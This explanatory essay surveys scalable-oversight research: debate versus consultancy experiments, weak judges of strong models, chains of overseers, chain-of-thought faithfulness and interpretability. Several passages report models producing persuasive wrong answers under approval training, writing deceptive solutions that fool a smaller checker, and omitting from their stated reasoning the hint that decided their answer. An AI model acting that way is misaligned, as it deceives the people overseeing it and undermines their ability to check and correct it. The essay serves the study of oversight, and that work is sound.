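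John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, doubts that this is generally true. In *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, he writes that if he researched any object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, someone whose screen is at a bad height adjusts their neck without thinking, and hours later has no idea why it hurts. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the same of work that people delegate to AI, which will be good in the ways they know to check but may be bad in others. If a system could be deadly without a certain property, and people could not check for that property, checking everything else would not be enough.

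Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that stops, but Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. The theory of P and NP doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Readers objected that testing a chair is still much easier than making one, and Wentworth's examples show only that checking can be hard, not that it is harder than making the object. They also concern faults that people overlook but could understand. Anyone told that their screen is too low can raise it and see whether the pain goes away, so a critic who knows which faults to look for would solve many of these problems. A critic would help less with choosing the refrigerator that best serves a person's long-term values, because nobody can say exactly what those values are. *Towards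 a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research on scalable oversight generally assumes problems that have some certificate of correctness, an assumption that excludes such choices.

People may also be able to supervise a system without judging each answer. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people approve a small number of short, stable decisions and let machines check every change to a program against them. A manager who cannot read code can still approve the rule that no customer may see another customer's invoices. But the rules protect people only against problems that somebody thought of in advance, which is the same worry Wentworth raises.

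### Stories the judges had not read

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on how well people judge AI answers in practice. People answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone.

Later researchers asked whether two opposing advisers would help more than one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with difficult questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who could read the story argued for opposite answers before a judge who could not. They revealed short quotations from it, which the judge knew to be genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In the comparison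 condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

| Experiment | Judge alone | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
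| Michael and colleagues, human judges | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The mistakes in the first experiment suggest why a second debater helps. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a human adviser, the adviser had kept the judge from seeing the relevant evidence. An opponent can quote that evidence. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a human debate, the honest debater had missed an argument or passage they could have used, a problem better debaters might avoid.

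However, the judges in these experiments were in the position of Yudkowsky's eleventh-century householders. They had the ability to answer and lacked only the text, because the researchers had chosen questions that people answered correctly when they could read the story without a time limit. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the earlier work in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge, so they think experiments should include those differences too.

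Missing information and missing ability need different remedies. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges looked for errors in answers based on a source text, with or without seeing the source. Being more capable did not make up for lacking the source. Judges without it marked 73% to 80% of the text of an error-free answer as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% for judges who had it. Showing the source to a judge who lacks it is an obvious remedy, but it would not help a judge who could not understand the source.

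### Judges with nothing hidden from them

Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, including problems in mathematics, science and logic. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate produced better results than a single adviser on all nine tasks in the study, but this is a modest achievement, since the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers without help is a better comparison. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

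*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a clearer benefit with a different kind of debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. The gap in ability was large in some pairings. In one, the proposer could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%.

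Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings, compared with hearing from the proposer alone. In those three, it added 7 to 16 points to a score that balances mistakes about right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate these two causes from general differences in ability. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

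If the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge only has to check that case. But a correct program has no such input, so a judge who accepts it is relying on the critic to have found any fault there was.

The judges in both studies were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with people. Its 507 participants judged pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

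Judges who read a debate chose the right statement 57.6% of the time afterwards, up from 41.3% before. Judges who questioned a single adviser did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but it left judges only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. On a different question about the same topic, asked after the debate, judges scored 58.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

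People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the same conditions. When several people's answers were combined, with more weight given to the confident ones, the verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further gain. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, for example, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

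Carro and colleagues did not hide a text from the judges, but most of their participants probably lacked knowledge rather than ability. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Anybody could understand the answer and find it with a search engine in a minute. So experiments with human judges have mostly tested what happens when the judges lack knowledge, and the experiments that best isolate a lack of ability have used models as judges.

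To fill this gap, researchers could give people difficult problems together with all the relevant material, a good teacher and several weeks to study. They could then keep only the problems that people still failed to solve or follow. Finally, they could test whether a debate helped the same people recognise the right answers. If it did, people would be able to judge answers they did not understand.

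### When the gap widens

Even if people can judge a slightly stronger system, they may fail with a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap in ability affects oversight by having language models play games in which one side oversees the other. They used Elo ratings, which predict results in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

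They expected general ability to matter only within a certain range. Below it a player cannot play the game at all, and above it more ability makes no difference. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a child who knows this and goes first will beat a superintelligent machine. If supervising a system were like this game, people could learn to do it well enough to be safe however capable the system became.

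In tests of debate, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were not much better at misleading them. This is encouraging, but the judges were models, and the debaters may have been too weak to show how well a far more persuasive system could mislead a judge.

Engels and colleagues also studied chains, in which people trust one system to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed, so adding steps stops helping quite soon. Suppose an overseer succeeds half the time against a system 400 points stronger. By the Elo formula, if one system is added halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With two evenly spaced systems in between, each of the three steps succeeds about 82% of the time, but all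 three succeed only about 56% of the time.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed through a chain of AI systems, in which each system oversees a stronger one. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the strongest system, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. The rates fell further for larger gaps. These figures depend on the particular games and models, so they are not estimates of how often people would succeed in practice. But a person at the start of a chain directly judges only the weakest system and has to trust the systems to oversee the rest.

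### Answers that sound right

Judging also becomes harder if training makes wrong answers more persuasive. Companies commonly use human ratings to train language models to produce answers that people approve of. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers for sounding true.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Raters then approve 74% of its answers overall. If the model learns to write wrong answers so convincingly that raters approve 80% of them, its overall approval rises to 86%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. To reach 86% without becoming more convincing, it would have to be right 90% of the time. The model will tend to learn whichever is easier.

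Researchers have found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers convince people more often, even if the model has not become more accurate. Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they generated several arguments and kept the one that an AI judge was most likely to approve. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard from two debaters, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the other.

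Another approach is to train models to write answers that are easy to check. Elasky and colleagues describe work by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a small model could evaluate. The strong model sometimes had to write correct solutions and sometimes wrong ones that would fool the small model. As training went on, the honest solutions became easier for people with limited time to check, but the faults in the deceptive ones became harder for them to spot.

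### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People could use this text to judge how the model reached an answer, as well as the answer itself, but only if they can follow the text and it reflects what the model actually computed.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) examined 14 models and found that many wrote reasoning that people and other models struggled to read, followed by clear answers. The reasoning tended to be less readable on harder questions, where people would need it most.

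In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning a model writes out is complete. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer but not the reason the model chose it.

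How much it matters whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer depends on why people are reading. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 340 + 68, which is 408. The reader can check each step, and the steps prove the answer even if the model found it in a different way. But someone who wants to know whether a hiring system penalises older applicants needs to know what actually caused its decisions. A sound argument for rejecting one applicant would not rule out that age played a part.

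Park similarly notes that an explanation in fluent English can be persuasive without being valid. He wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a machine can check, though he accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. Attempts to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture show that such checking still takes someone who knows the mathematics well enough to notice what is missing. One automated attempt filled the gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results it needed. Park calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity, and argues that a country that stops training mathematicians will lose that capacity even if machines keep supplying proofs.

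### Distinctions without names

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly. In one experiment that Park describes, they trained a small network on remainder arithmetic, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 gives 2. The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotating around a circle. Nobody had taught it this method or expected it, but the researchers recognised the mathematics, so they could explain what the network did.

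In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether large language models also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. Nobody has yet been able to name a concept that people cannot have, and a xeno-representation would be a candidate.

Pierucci and colleagues' formal argument resembles David Wolpert's argument about mathematics, since there are more ways to divide the internal states of an idealised network into two groups than there are finite descriptions. In a real network every division has some description, but most descriptions would be far too long to use. They acknowledge, however, that nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in the model's behaviour. The argument shows that xeno-representations could exist, but it doesn't establish that any model has one.

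Researchers have mostly found familiar things inside language models, such as features for sentiment, places and refusing a request. This may be because models learn mainly from human writing. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers usually start with a human concept and search for it, or judge a discovery by whether they can label it. These methods would miss anything unfamiliar. They also describe research suggesting that only part of a model's internal activity can affect what it says about itself, so asking the model might not reveal the rest.

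One proposal is to look inside a model for a pattern that researchers can find repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, and that no description fits well. People could supervise such a pattern to some extent without understanding it. They could record when it was active, learn which actions tended to follow, and suppress it if those actions were harmful. But they would be less able to predict its effect in a new situation.

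People might still be able to learn a pattern that no description fits today. The directions that researchers found in AlphaZero had no names either, yet grandmasters improved after studying examples of them. The same kind of teaching could test a candidate xeno-representation. Researchers could show people many texts that activate the pattern and many that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. People who sorted them correctly would have learned at least part of the distinction, even if they had no word for it. If people still failed after years of practice, but another AI system quickly learned to sort the texts from the same examples, that would be better evidence than anyone has now that the concept is beyond human understanding.
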